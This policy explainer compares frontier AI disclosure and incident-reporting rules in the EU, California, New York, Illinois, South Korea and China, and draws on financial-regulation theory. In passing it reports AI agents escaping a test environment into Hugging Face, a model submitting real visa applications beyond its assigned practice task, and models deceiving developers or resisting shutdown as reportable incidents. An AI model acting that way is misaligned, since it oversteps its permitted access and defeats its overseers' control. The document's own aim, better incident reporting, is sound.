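# Coordinating Frontier AI Disclosure Rules Across Countries

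## What frontier AI disclosure rules are and why countries try to coordinate them

Frontier AI disclosure rules require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to reveal what they know about the dangers of those models. Some rules require companies to publish this information, while others require them to send it to a public authority, often in confidence. California enacted the first US state law of this kind in September 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, and other jurisdictions have their own laws. Because a small group of companies must answer to all of these authorities, governments have begun to discuss how the rules could be made compatible.

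A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and helping to plan a chemistry experiment. A statute can't simply use "most capable of its time" as its test, because companies need to know in advance whether the statute applies to them. Legislators therefore usually start from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model, and often add a test of the developer's revenue. The law firm Skadden, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), told developers to check both their models and their revenue against the Californian definitions. Compute only approximates capability, but a company can calculate it early, before it can test what the model can do.

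The developer of such a model knows more about it than outsiders do. It has the training records, the results of its own tests (including tests on versions without safeguards), the logs of how customers use and misuse the product, and sometimes a stronger model that only its own staff can use. Most outsiders can do little more than put questions to the finished product. Philipp Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, compares this with banking before 2008, when firms also knew far more than their supervisors. He writes that digital supervisors have to police systems whose workings come to light "partially, late, or not at all". He proposes imposing reporting duties before trouble starts.

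Developers' knowledge of their own models is limited, though. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report, which found that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models operate. The quality of the code that language models could write surprised their developers. Third parties can also train a released model further on their own data, giving it abilities that the original developer never tested. A disclosure rule can make developers share what they know, but where nobody has the knowledge yet, it can at most make them look for it.

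### Three flows of information

Discussions of "transparency" or "reporting" often run together three flows with different senders and recipients.

Public disclosure makes a developer's information available to everyone. California's law requires large developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Journalists, regulators in other countries and rival companies can all read these documents, so developers will want to leave out whatever would help an attacker or a competitor.

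Regulator reporting goes from the developer to an authority. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models give a safety and security report to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission, before they place a model on the market. They also report serious incidents to the office within days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A serious incident is an event involving a frontier model that must be reported, and each law defines it differently. A single statute can require both kinds of disclosure, as California's does by also having developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

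The third flow, intergovernmental notification, is a warning or report that one government passes to another. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what a notification would contain. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a work in progress. He said each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

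This last flow depends on the one before it, because a government can warn other countries only about incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from the developer unless it discovers them itself. The United States has an extra step. California's reports go to a state office in Sacramento, which would have to pass them to the federal government because the federal government controls the channel to Beijing.

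Companies also exchange warnings with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes this continuous, two-way exchange from incident reporting, which follows a specific event and normally runs one way, from company to authority. The Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if what they say can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties because they would be subject to them. But the Forum is right that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, which requires staff who can understand a warning and are on duty whenever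 it arrives.

### What each kind of arrangement can compel

Governments can coordinate these flows through several kinds of arrangement, and the differences in legal force are large.

A regulator network is a standing group of national agencies that cooperate directly, without a treaty between their states. Its members can compare methods, test models together and agree on a shared template. Agencies with legal powers at home can then put the template into effect, but the network cannot give orders to companies or to its own members. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are government bodies that test advanced models. The network promises in its mission statement to work jointly on research, testing and guidance "in line with our mandates". Most of the institutes' mandates don't include the power to demand documents from developers,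 so this network is weaker than a network of banking supervisors would be.

Standards bodies write technical or reporting standards, which bind only where a law or contract adopts them. Some standards spread without any law. Kerry and colleagues give the example of the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on protocols that a loose collection of organisations maintains. Operators follow these protocols because they cannot connect to anyone otherwise. A developer who leaves a chapter out of a safety report faces no comparable consequence, so developers will probably follow a reporting standard only if a law or a large customer requires it.

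Soft law consists of agreed rules or commitments that are not legally binding. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks governments for common standards and for ways to share reports of serious incidents. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list. The statement creates no agency and no mandatory testing, as the Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A signatory that does nothing will face embarrassment at most. Soft law has more effect when it is tied to a binding law, as the EU's Code of Practice is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for meeting the obligations of the AI Act, so a developer that declines to sign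 must still comply with the Act.

A treaty is binding, but only on the states that join it. This limit matters a good deal for frontier AI because so few countries have frontier developers. A treaty's duties generally apply to companies once their governments have written them into domestic law. A framework convention is a type of treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detail to later protocols. The Council of Europe adopted one on AI in 2024.

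Under all four arrangements, the orders a developer must obey come from jurisdictions with legal power over it. Coordination can make those orders more similar and let authorities share the information they receive, but it does not replace the orders.

### Why governments want to coordinate

People seldom use a model only where its developer trained it. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the text of that November's Paris Call, signatories affirm that frontier models cross borders "in their development, deployment and impact". The home jurisdiction, where the developer is based, can inspect offices and question staff. A host jurisdiction, where customers use the model, bears some of the risk but may have no more than a local sales office to contact. It can make disclosure a condition of selling there, but a small market that tries this alone may lose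 the product. Developers find it harder to ignore the same request from several host governments.

Developers could also evade the rules by splitting their work across borders, as Robert Trager of Oxford University argued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (reported in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). A company could spread one training run over several compute providers (firms that rent out computing power) in different countries. Suppose a law applies above a computing threshold T, and the company does 0.4T of the training in each of three countries. The total of 1.2T brings the model under the law, but each provider sees only 0.4T and has nothing unusual to report. Only someone who can add the three figures would notice. Trager conceded that the providers' customers would worry about confidentiality,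 and proposed collecting only metadata where possible. He also conceded that governments would probably want exemptions for national security.

Countries also coordinate so that they can warn each other. Customers in many countries may be using copies of the same model, so a method of defeating its safeguards that works in Toronto will probably work in Seoul the same day. The leaders who signed the September call referred to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first authority to learn of a problem can give the others time to protect themselves, provided it knows whom to call and is legally allowed to tell them.

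Companies most often cite cost as the reason to coordinate. A developer that must describe one model in several formats, using several sets of definitions, pays lawyers and engineers to repeat nearly the same work. This expense is perhaps not decisive for companies that can afford to train frontier models, and the problem for regulators seems more serious. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, which makes the data hard to compare. Definitions that differ between countries have the same effect, even when every company interprets them correctly. If one law counts attempted thefts of a model and another counts only successful ones, the first regulator may receive five reports from a company in a year while the second receives one from the same company. Neither regulator can tell from the totals whether the level of danger differs between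 the two countries or only the reporting requirements do.

### The case against haste

When countries adopt a common rule, they also share its mistakes. The compute threshold may be one such mistake. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities out of smaller training runs, a law based only on compute will miss models it should cover. A legislature can amend its own statute, but changing a threshold set by an agreement among thirty states may require the consent of all thirty. Legislators also change their minds about AI quickly. Paech notes that by May 2026, when the EU's AI Act had barely begun to apply, EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk AI systems, some of them until 2028.

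In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues called efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature". They prefer many overlapping forums, some of which they expect to fail, because governments can learn from the variety as they would from natural experiments. They acknowledge that their own example, the internet, supports this caution, because its engineers settled on shared designs with weaknesses that others later had to repair to improve security and privacy.

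Waiting to coordinate also has drawbacks. Paech argues that delay is never neutral, because companies and markets settle into whatever arrangement exists and become harder to move each year. The Frontier Model Forum expects that the institutions now taking shape will be hard to revise if a major incident forces governments to act under pressure. Countries that try different rules also learn little if nobody can compare the results. Ten countries with ten definitions of an incident will not find out which works best unless they record at least a few facts in the same way, such as the model, the date and the harm. Even countries that want to keep their rules different therefore need a few common ones. The argument for variety is strongest against settling contested questions early, especially who must report and at what threshold. It hardly applies to a list of contact points, which officials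 can correct in a day.

### Finance as a comparison

People looking for precedents usually turn to financial regulation. Banks and funds operate beyond the reach of their national supervisors, and these firms can move business to wherever the rules are lightest. Their risks are also hard to see from outside. According to Paech, before 2008 a shadow-banking sector of about $60 trillion did the work of banks almost entirely unseen by regulators, and when its short-term funding froze, losses spread to money-market funds. After the crisis, governments built reporting systems for derivatives, and supervisors set up permanent arrangements for cooperating across borders. Frontier AI poses the same initial problems, so it is useful to know what financial regulators tried.

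Paech himself notes one weakness in the comparison. Financial supervisors could agree on stability as a shared goal after 2008, whereas governments want conflicting things from digital regulation in areas such as privacy, competition and free expression. But he is writing about the digital economy as a whole. Disclosure about catastrophic risk is a narrower subject, and presumably no government wants a chatbot to help strangers make a pathogen.

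Finance also has many firms in many countries, and most countries are home to some banks and host to others. Their governments therefore have a reason to treat foreign banks as they would like other governments to treat their own. Frontier development is far more concentrated. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany together. An agreement needs fewer parties when there are so few home jurisdictions, but it can lose most of its content if one of them refuses to join, and host countries have little to offer in exchange except access to their markets.

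Governments are more likely to refuse to share information that has military value. A model's unexpected ability to break into computer systems might be useful to its home country's armed forces, unlike a bank's concealed loss, so a government that learns of it through a confidential report has a motive to keep it quiet. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips in order to keep its lead, and President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same two governments are building the incident channel, so their rivalry does not rule out every exchange, but it suggests that they will agree to warn each other about accidents well before they agree to describe what their best models can do.

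Measurement may be the deepest difference. Bank capital and losses are measured in money, and accountants have long argued over how to count them, yet supervisors still failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. Dangerous capability has no such unit. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree, because the result depends on the questions they ask and on the tools and time they allow it. The signatories in Paris were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluation in November 2026. Until they have one, two regulators could use identical forms and receive the same score for two different models, yet have no good reason to think the models are equally dangerous.

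## Compare the disclosure and reporting rules now in force

Regulators still use different forms, and their laws cover different events. A developer that sells one model worldwide has to ask six questions about each law: whether the law applies to it, what it must publish, what it must send to an authority, which events count as serious incidents, how long it has to report one, and who may read the report. Comparing deadlines first can mislead, because a 24-hour limit does not apply to a developer whose model falls below the law's threshold, or to an event outside the law's definition of an incident.

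As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the same date for Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate engrossed, delays the safety framework and the audits until then but puts no date on the reporting section, so a cautious developer would be ready to report incidents by January 2027.

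### Who has to comply

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication), according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Under the Illinois text, this total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, although neither stage would exceed it alone.

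The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, shows the effect of the lower threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ and about fifteen were between the two thresholds, so the EU threshold covered roughly six times as many. These estimates are probably too low because developers seldom publish their training compute. CSIS also wrongly gives the unit as operations per second, a measure of computer speed. The laws count total operations, so a developer can't stay below a threshold by training more slowly.

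California's SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents, according to the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack. Large developers, which the law identifies by revenue, have further duties. CSIS therefore overstates the role of revenue when it describes the law as covering only models above 10²⁶ operations whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. A start-up that earns $40 million and rents enough computing power to cross the threshold doesn't have to publish a safety framework, but it must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

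According to Mondaq's interpretation, all three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based. This includes nearly every major developer in the world.

### What developers publish and what they file

The regimes are most alike in the documents they require. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that all nine include a written safety framework, publication of that framework, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. Not all six state bills have become law. California's governor vetoed one, and those in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at an early stage. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers only enacted laws and groups the three states' statutes under transparency,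 safety frameworks and incident reporting. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The Illinois text fits Bailey's grouping. By the time it deploys a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework covering, among other things, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they decide whether to deploy. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions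 and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The main addition is a yearly independent audit, with a redacted copy of the auditor's report made public.

Two companies can comply with these rules by publishing documents of very different value. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. Developers have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company with thin safety practices complies if it describes them accurately and then follows them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that this is deliberate, because the law trusts companies to design their own practices and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. The reports will therefore be useful for comparing companies only when somebody can check them.

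Under the European rules, companies send more of the detail to the regulator. Signatories of the Code of Practice file their framework and model reports with the AI Office, but publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSIS lists publishing the framework as common ground, but this can mean a long public document in California and a short summary in the EU. California and Illinois also require large developers to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, by default every three months in Illinois.

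### What counts as a serious incident

The regimes differ most on incidents. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. Qualifying results include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. CSIS also lists serious cybersecurity breaches under the Act, but that category comes from the Code of Practice.

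The difference matters in practice because many recent incidents were break-ins that injured nobody. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the duty in Article 55 of the Act depends on this one definition, whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. LawAI thinks the uncertainty may be part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret the definition according to the law's purpose.

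The American laws set a higher bar. The Illinois text lists four critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

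A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. CSIS puts "and" between the two figures instead of "or", which would make the test far harder to meet. Only the item about deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

Developers and officials had to apply these definitions after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. EU law may not have required the notification, since companies can report as a precaution. But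 the case shows that foreign authorities can learn of an incident under their own regime even when the developer's home state has no right to a report.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself told the government. The episode would not have met the injury or damage tests in the state laws, because nobody was injured and the department did not process the applications, but it is the kind of early evidence that regulators say they want.

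### Deadlines, recipients and readers

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois gives 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. CSIS lists the Illinois limit as 15 days, but the engrossed text and National Law Review's account of the signed Act both contradict this. New York also allows 72 hours. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that New York's law combines incident reporting with a new oversight office. In all three states, the limit drops to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

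The EU AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets four specific limits: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. CSIS concludes that developers have longer to report in Europe than under most of the US bills, which is true of a death but not of every incident. A developer whose model has brought down a power grid must report sooner under the Code than under the ordinary limit in any of the three states.

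Few people will be able to read these reports. California exempted them from its Public Records Act. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute says only that officials "may" share them, and it also lists the federal government and other state agencies as recipients. Illinois lists the same recipients, and neither state includes a foreign authority. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2029 in Illinois. The Californian start date for summaries may explain why CSIS gives January 2027 as the date SB 53 itself applies, a year after it took effect.

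| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones that the AI Office designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same compute and revenue figures | Same compute and revenue figures |
| What they publish | Code: summaries, where these help to manage risk | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | As California, plus a redacted yearly audit |
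| What goes to the regulator | Incident reports; Code: full framework and model reports | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; contact and ownership details |
| What counts as an incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible infrastructure disruption, rights violations; Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Closely similar to California | Closely similar to California |
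| Deadline | Act: without undue delay; Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Who may see the report | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; it may share with the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | The state's oversight office | Emergency agency and Attorney General; same onward list as California |

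### South Korea and China

South Korea and China regulate the same technology, but their rules don't fit the table well. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold but leaves the figure to a presidential decree, which the government can change without parliament. Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This is regulator reporting, but it mostly covers how a company manages risk. The Act has no close counterpart to the 72-hour incident report required in New York and Illinois.

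China has no general statute on frontier models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of model size, and require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could sway public opinion. Duties to report incidents come mainly from cybersecurity law, which sets deadlines in hours and applies to whoever operates the affected network. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital in Wuhan, the hospital might have to report within the day while the agent's foreign developer had no duty to report. China's deadline of a few hours is therefore hard to compare with California's 15 days, because California's applies to the developer and China's applies to a network operator that may know nothing about the model.

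### The gap in US federal law

As of early November 2026, no US federal law required frontier developers to report incidents. In October, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer recounts. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

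In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill in Congress that would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department. The bill would cover attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and some dangerous capabilities, even if no one had been injured. Moran's announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, said the country had lacked a clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also send critical incident reports to Commerce, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

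### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have to govern models that companies build elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, counting the EU as one, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the primary texts provision by provision in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded the confirmed absence of a rule as a finding, which ordinary inventories of AI policy do not do. Their figures are current as of 30 July 2026.

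Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions agree on the form of the rules but differ on their legal force. Their study counts provisions, so a country with one strong statute can look weaker than one with ten strategy papers, though the share in binding law partly corrects for this.

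Their finding on incident reporting explains why ranking countries by reporting deadline would not show how strict they are about AI. Most reporting duties come from laws written for other purposes, and they bind whoever those laws already covered, such as deployers, platforms and supervised firms. Suppose one country requires AI incidents to be reported within 72 hours under data-protection law, and another requires it within four hours under banking rules. The shorter deadline doesn't make the second country stricter about AI, because it applies only to banks, for failures of banking services. A developer whose model harmed people in any other way would not have to report under those rules.

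The laws written for frontier models also have gaps. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that the two differ even in their categories of harm. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or requires developers to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in their own sample. If one fault in a model causes forty minor failures in forty hospitals, each failure may fall below the reporting threshold and no regulator will see the pattern.

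### One incident under each set of rules

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions and deadlines work together. A Californian developer earns $2 billion a year. It has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and all three states, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 09:00 on day 0, in March 2027, its staff find that an agent running on the model has locked a hospital in Lyon out of its patient records and operating schedule. They already know their model is responsible, so every reporting period can start at once. We assume that the Illinois reporting duty is in force by then and that each "day" in a deadline means 24 hours. Some legal systems count to the end of the last day instead, which would give the developer a few more hours.

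Suppose first that no patient has been harmed but the hospital can't recover its system. In the EU this probably counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the AI Office should have a report by 09:00 on day 2. None of the three state laws applies, because there is no death or injury, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

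If the hospital restores everything from backups that afternoon, the disruption is not irreversible, and the EU duty may not apply either. The developer could still owe a report by 09:00 on day 5 if the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Otherwise, no authority in any of these jurisdictions is certain to receive a report, even though an AI agent closed a hospital for half a day.

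Now suppose that the system comes back but a patient has died because surgeons had to postpone an operation. Under the Code, the developer has until 09:00 on day 10 to report. In the United States, its duty to report depends on whether it had lost control of the model, a phrase that the engrossed Illinois bill does not define. If the agent acted against its instructions, the case for reporting is strong. The deadline is then 09:00 on day 3 in New York and Illinois, and day 15 in California. If a criminal customer told the agent to attack the hospital and it obeyed, the developer can argue that this was misuse of a model that worked as its user intended. One death is not a catastrophe under the statutes, so if that argument is right, the developer does not have to report to any of the three states.

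The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, but an event like this one becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has died or been injured. The rule therefore doesn't require an urgent report while patients are in danger but still unharmed. Once one has died and others remain at risk, the developer has until 09:00 on day 1 to tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction. For a hospital in Lyon, that is presumably a French authority, though legislators in California and Illinois probably had their own police in mind.

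| What happened | EU AI Office (under the Code) | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| System lost for good, nobody harmed | 09:00, day 2 | No report due | No report due |
| System restored, nobody harmed | 09:00, day 5 if a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise perhaps none | No report due | No report due |
| System restored, one death after loss of control | 09:00, day 10 | Office of Emergency Services: 09:00, day 15 | State authorities: 09:00, day 3 |
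| As above, with other patients in immediate danger | 09:00, day 10 | An appropriate authority: 09:00, day 1; Office of Emergency Services: 09:00, day 15 | An appropriate authority: 09:00, day 1; state authorities: 09:00, day 3 |

The US has no federal reporting deadline, and South Korea's Act sets none for this scenario. The Chinese rules apply only if the agent also disrupted a network in China.

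Moving the hospital to Toronto affects the host country more than the developer. The state definitions don't restrict where the victim must be, so a death in Toronto counts as much as one in Los Angeles. It is less clear whether the EU duty covers harm outside the Union. If the hospital were in Lyon, the AI Office might at least pass a warning to the French authorities, but no provision in the state statutes would get a report to a Canadian official. Canadian officials would have to rely on the hospital or on a courtesy call from the company.

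### Common errors in comparing the rules

People often compare the lengths of two reporting periods without checking when each begins. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 says that developers must report within 15 days "of the incident", but the statute counts from when the developer discovers it. If an agent began corrupting records 20 days before anyone noticed, the committee's wording would put the deadline five days before the developer knew of the problem, while the statute would give the developer 15 days after noticing it.

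The same problem affects the comparison between Illinois and California. Suppose engineers see suspicious logs on day 0, enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and confirm it on day 4. The Illinois period starts with that reasonable belief and ends on day 3, before the confirmation. California's 15 days run from discovery, so if discovery means confirmation, the report is due on day 19. The two deadlines are then 16 days apart, although the stated periods differ by only 12. Under the Code of Practice, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer read about problems at a hospital on day 0 and traced them to its own model a week later, the two-day period would start on day 7.

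The Code's reporting limits of two, five, ten and fifteen days are voluntary commitments by the companies that signed it, although many summaries present them as the EU's legal deadlines. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, only has to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", and the AI Office would have to argue what that phrase means in each case. The Code's limits would be an obvious yardstick, but where the limit is two days, Meta could defend a report on day 4 in a way that a signatory could not.

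The risk of confusion is greater in Washington, because the White House said in October that developers "must" disclose incidents at once. Companies that depend on federal contracts or goodwill may well comply, but a court cannot fine a developer for ignoring a task force's statement. A foreign regulator that treated the statement as equivalent to its own law would be relying on a duty that Congress has not created.

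## Find out where national regulators' interests diverge

Some differences between disclosure laws are probably accidents of drafting. For example, California starts its reporting period at "discovery", while Illinois starts at "reasonable belief". California doesn't seem to gain anything from the difference, and officials from the two states could agree on one phrase. Other differences last because a government, or a company it listens to, would lose something by giving them up, so better drafting won't remove them.

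Political scientists have studied the same problem in finance, where regulators spent the 1980s and 1990s trying to agree on common rules and often failed. Beth Simmons examined what other countries gain or lose when the leading financial centre changes its rules. David Singer examined the domestic pressures on regulators, and Daniel Drezner asked whether the governments with the largest markets agree. Their theories suggest different places where AI regulators' interests may diverge.

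### Simmons: copying the dominant centre

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) starts from American dominance in finance. The American stock market made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets, so American regulators could write rules to suit conditions at home and keep them even if no other country followed. Simmons takes a new American rule as given and asks how foreign regulators react. In her account, this depends on whether they gain by copying the rule and whether their refusal would harm the dominant centre. The combinations give four outcomes, each illustrated with a case from finance.

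| | Others gain by copying | Others gain nothing by copying, or gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal harms the centre** | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help (bank capital) | The centre applies political pressure, usually through an international body (money laundering) |
| **Refusal does the centre little harm** | Markets spread the rule almost unaided (accounting for share listings) | Little harmonisation, and a minor role for international bodies (sharing information about securities fraud) |

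Capital rules require a bank to hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses. After the United States and Britain agreed on a common approach, other countries had a commercial reason to copy it, because foreign banks were wary of dealing with banks under looser rules. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had capital requirements, and 92 per cent reported using a similar method, though Simmons acknowledges that the figures may be exaggerated. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes the same motive in poorer countries, where large banks and regulators want a better reputation with foreign investors and supervisors.

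Money laundering creates the opposite incentive. As more countries require banks to report suspicious cash, a country that keeps its banking secrecy can charge more for it. A 1988 US law let the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing system, through which banks settle dollar payments. The threat achieved little, partly because the US Treasury opposed it and Americans feared retaliation against their own banks. Wealthy countries then set up the Financial Action Task Force, which embarrasses governments into changing their laws. Turkey gave in after several years of this pressure, but Simmons judged the overall result far from complete.

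In accounting, American regulators did not have to persuade the German government of anything, because companies that wanted American investors paid the cost of switching to American rules. When Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results under those rules to list its shares in New York, a profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion.

Simmons's predictions were less accurate for securities fraud. She expected little harmonisation, yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had made more than ninety bilateral arrangements for sharing information. Her explanation is that regulators can deal with fraud's limited damage one country at a time. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after exchanges in Singapore and Osaka had each held part of the information about its dangerous trading. Regulators then began to see this kind of information as a way to detect threats to the whole system,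 and in 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed a joint agreement with 14 regulators. An issue can move from one cell of the table to another when people change their minds about how far the harm will spread.

Simmons chose her four cases to illustrate the four cells. The cases are good evidence that each mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the result.

### Singer: pressure at home

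Some financial regulators in rich countries campaign for common international rules that others resist. Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, explains this difference with a principal-agent framework, in which the legislature (the principal) delegates work to the regulator (the agent). Legislators want a stable financial system, but they also want domestic firms to compete with foreign ones, and strict rules improve stability while making domestic firms less competitive. Singer argues that regulators seek common standards when they can no longer satisfy both demands on their own.

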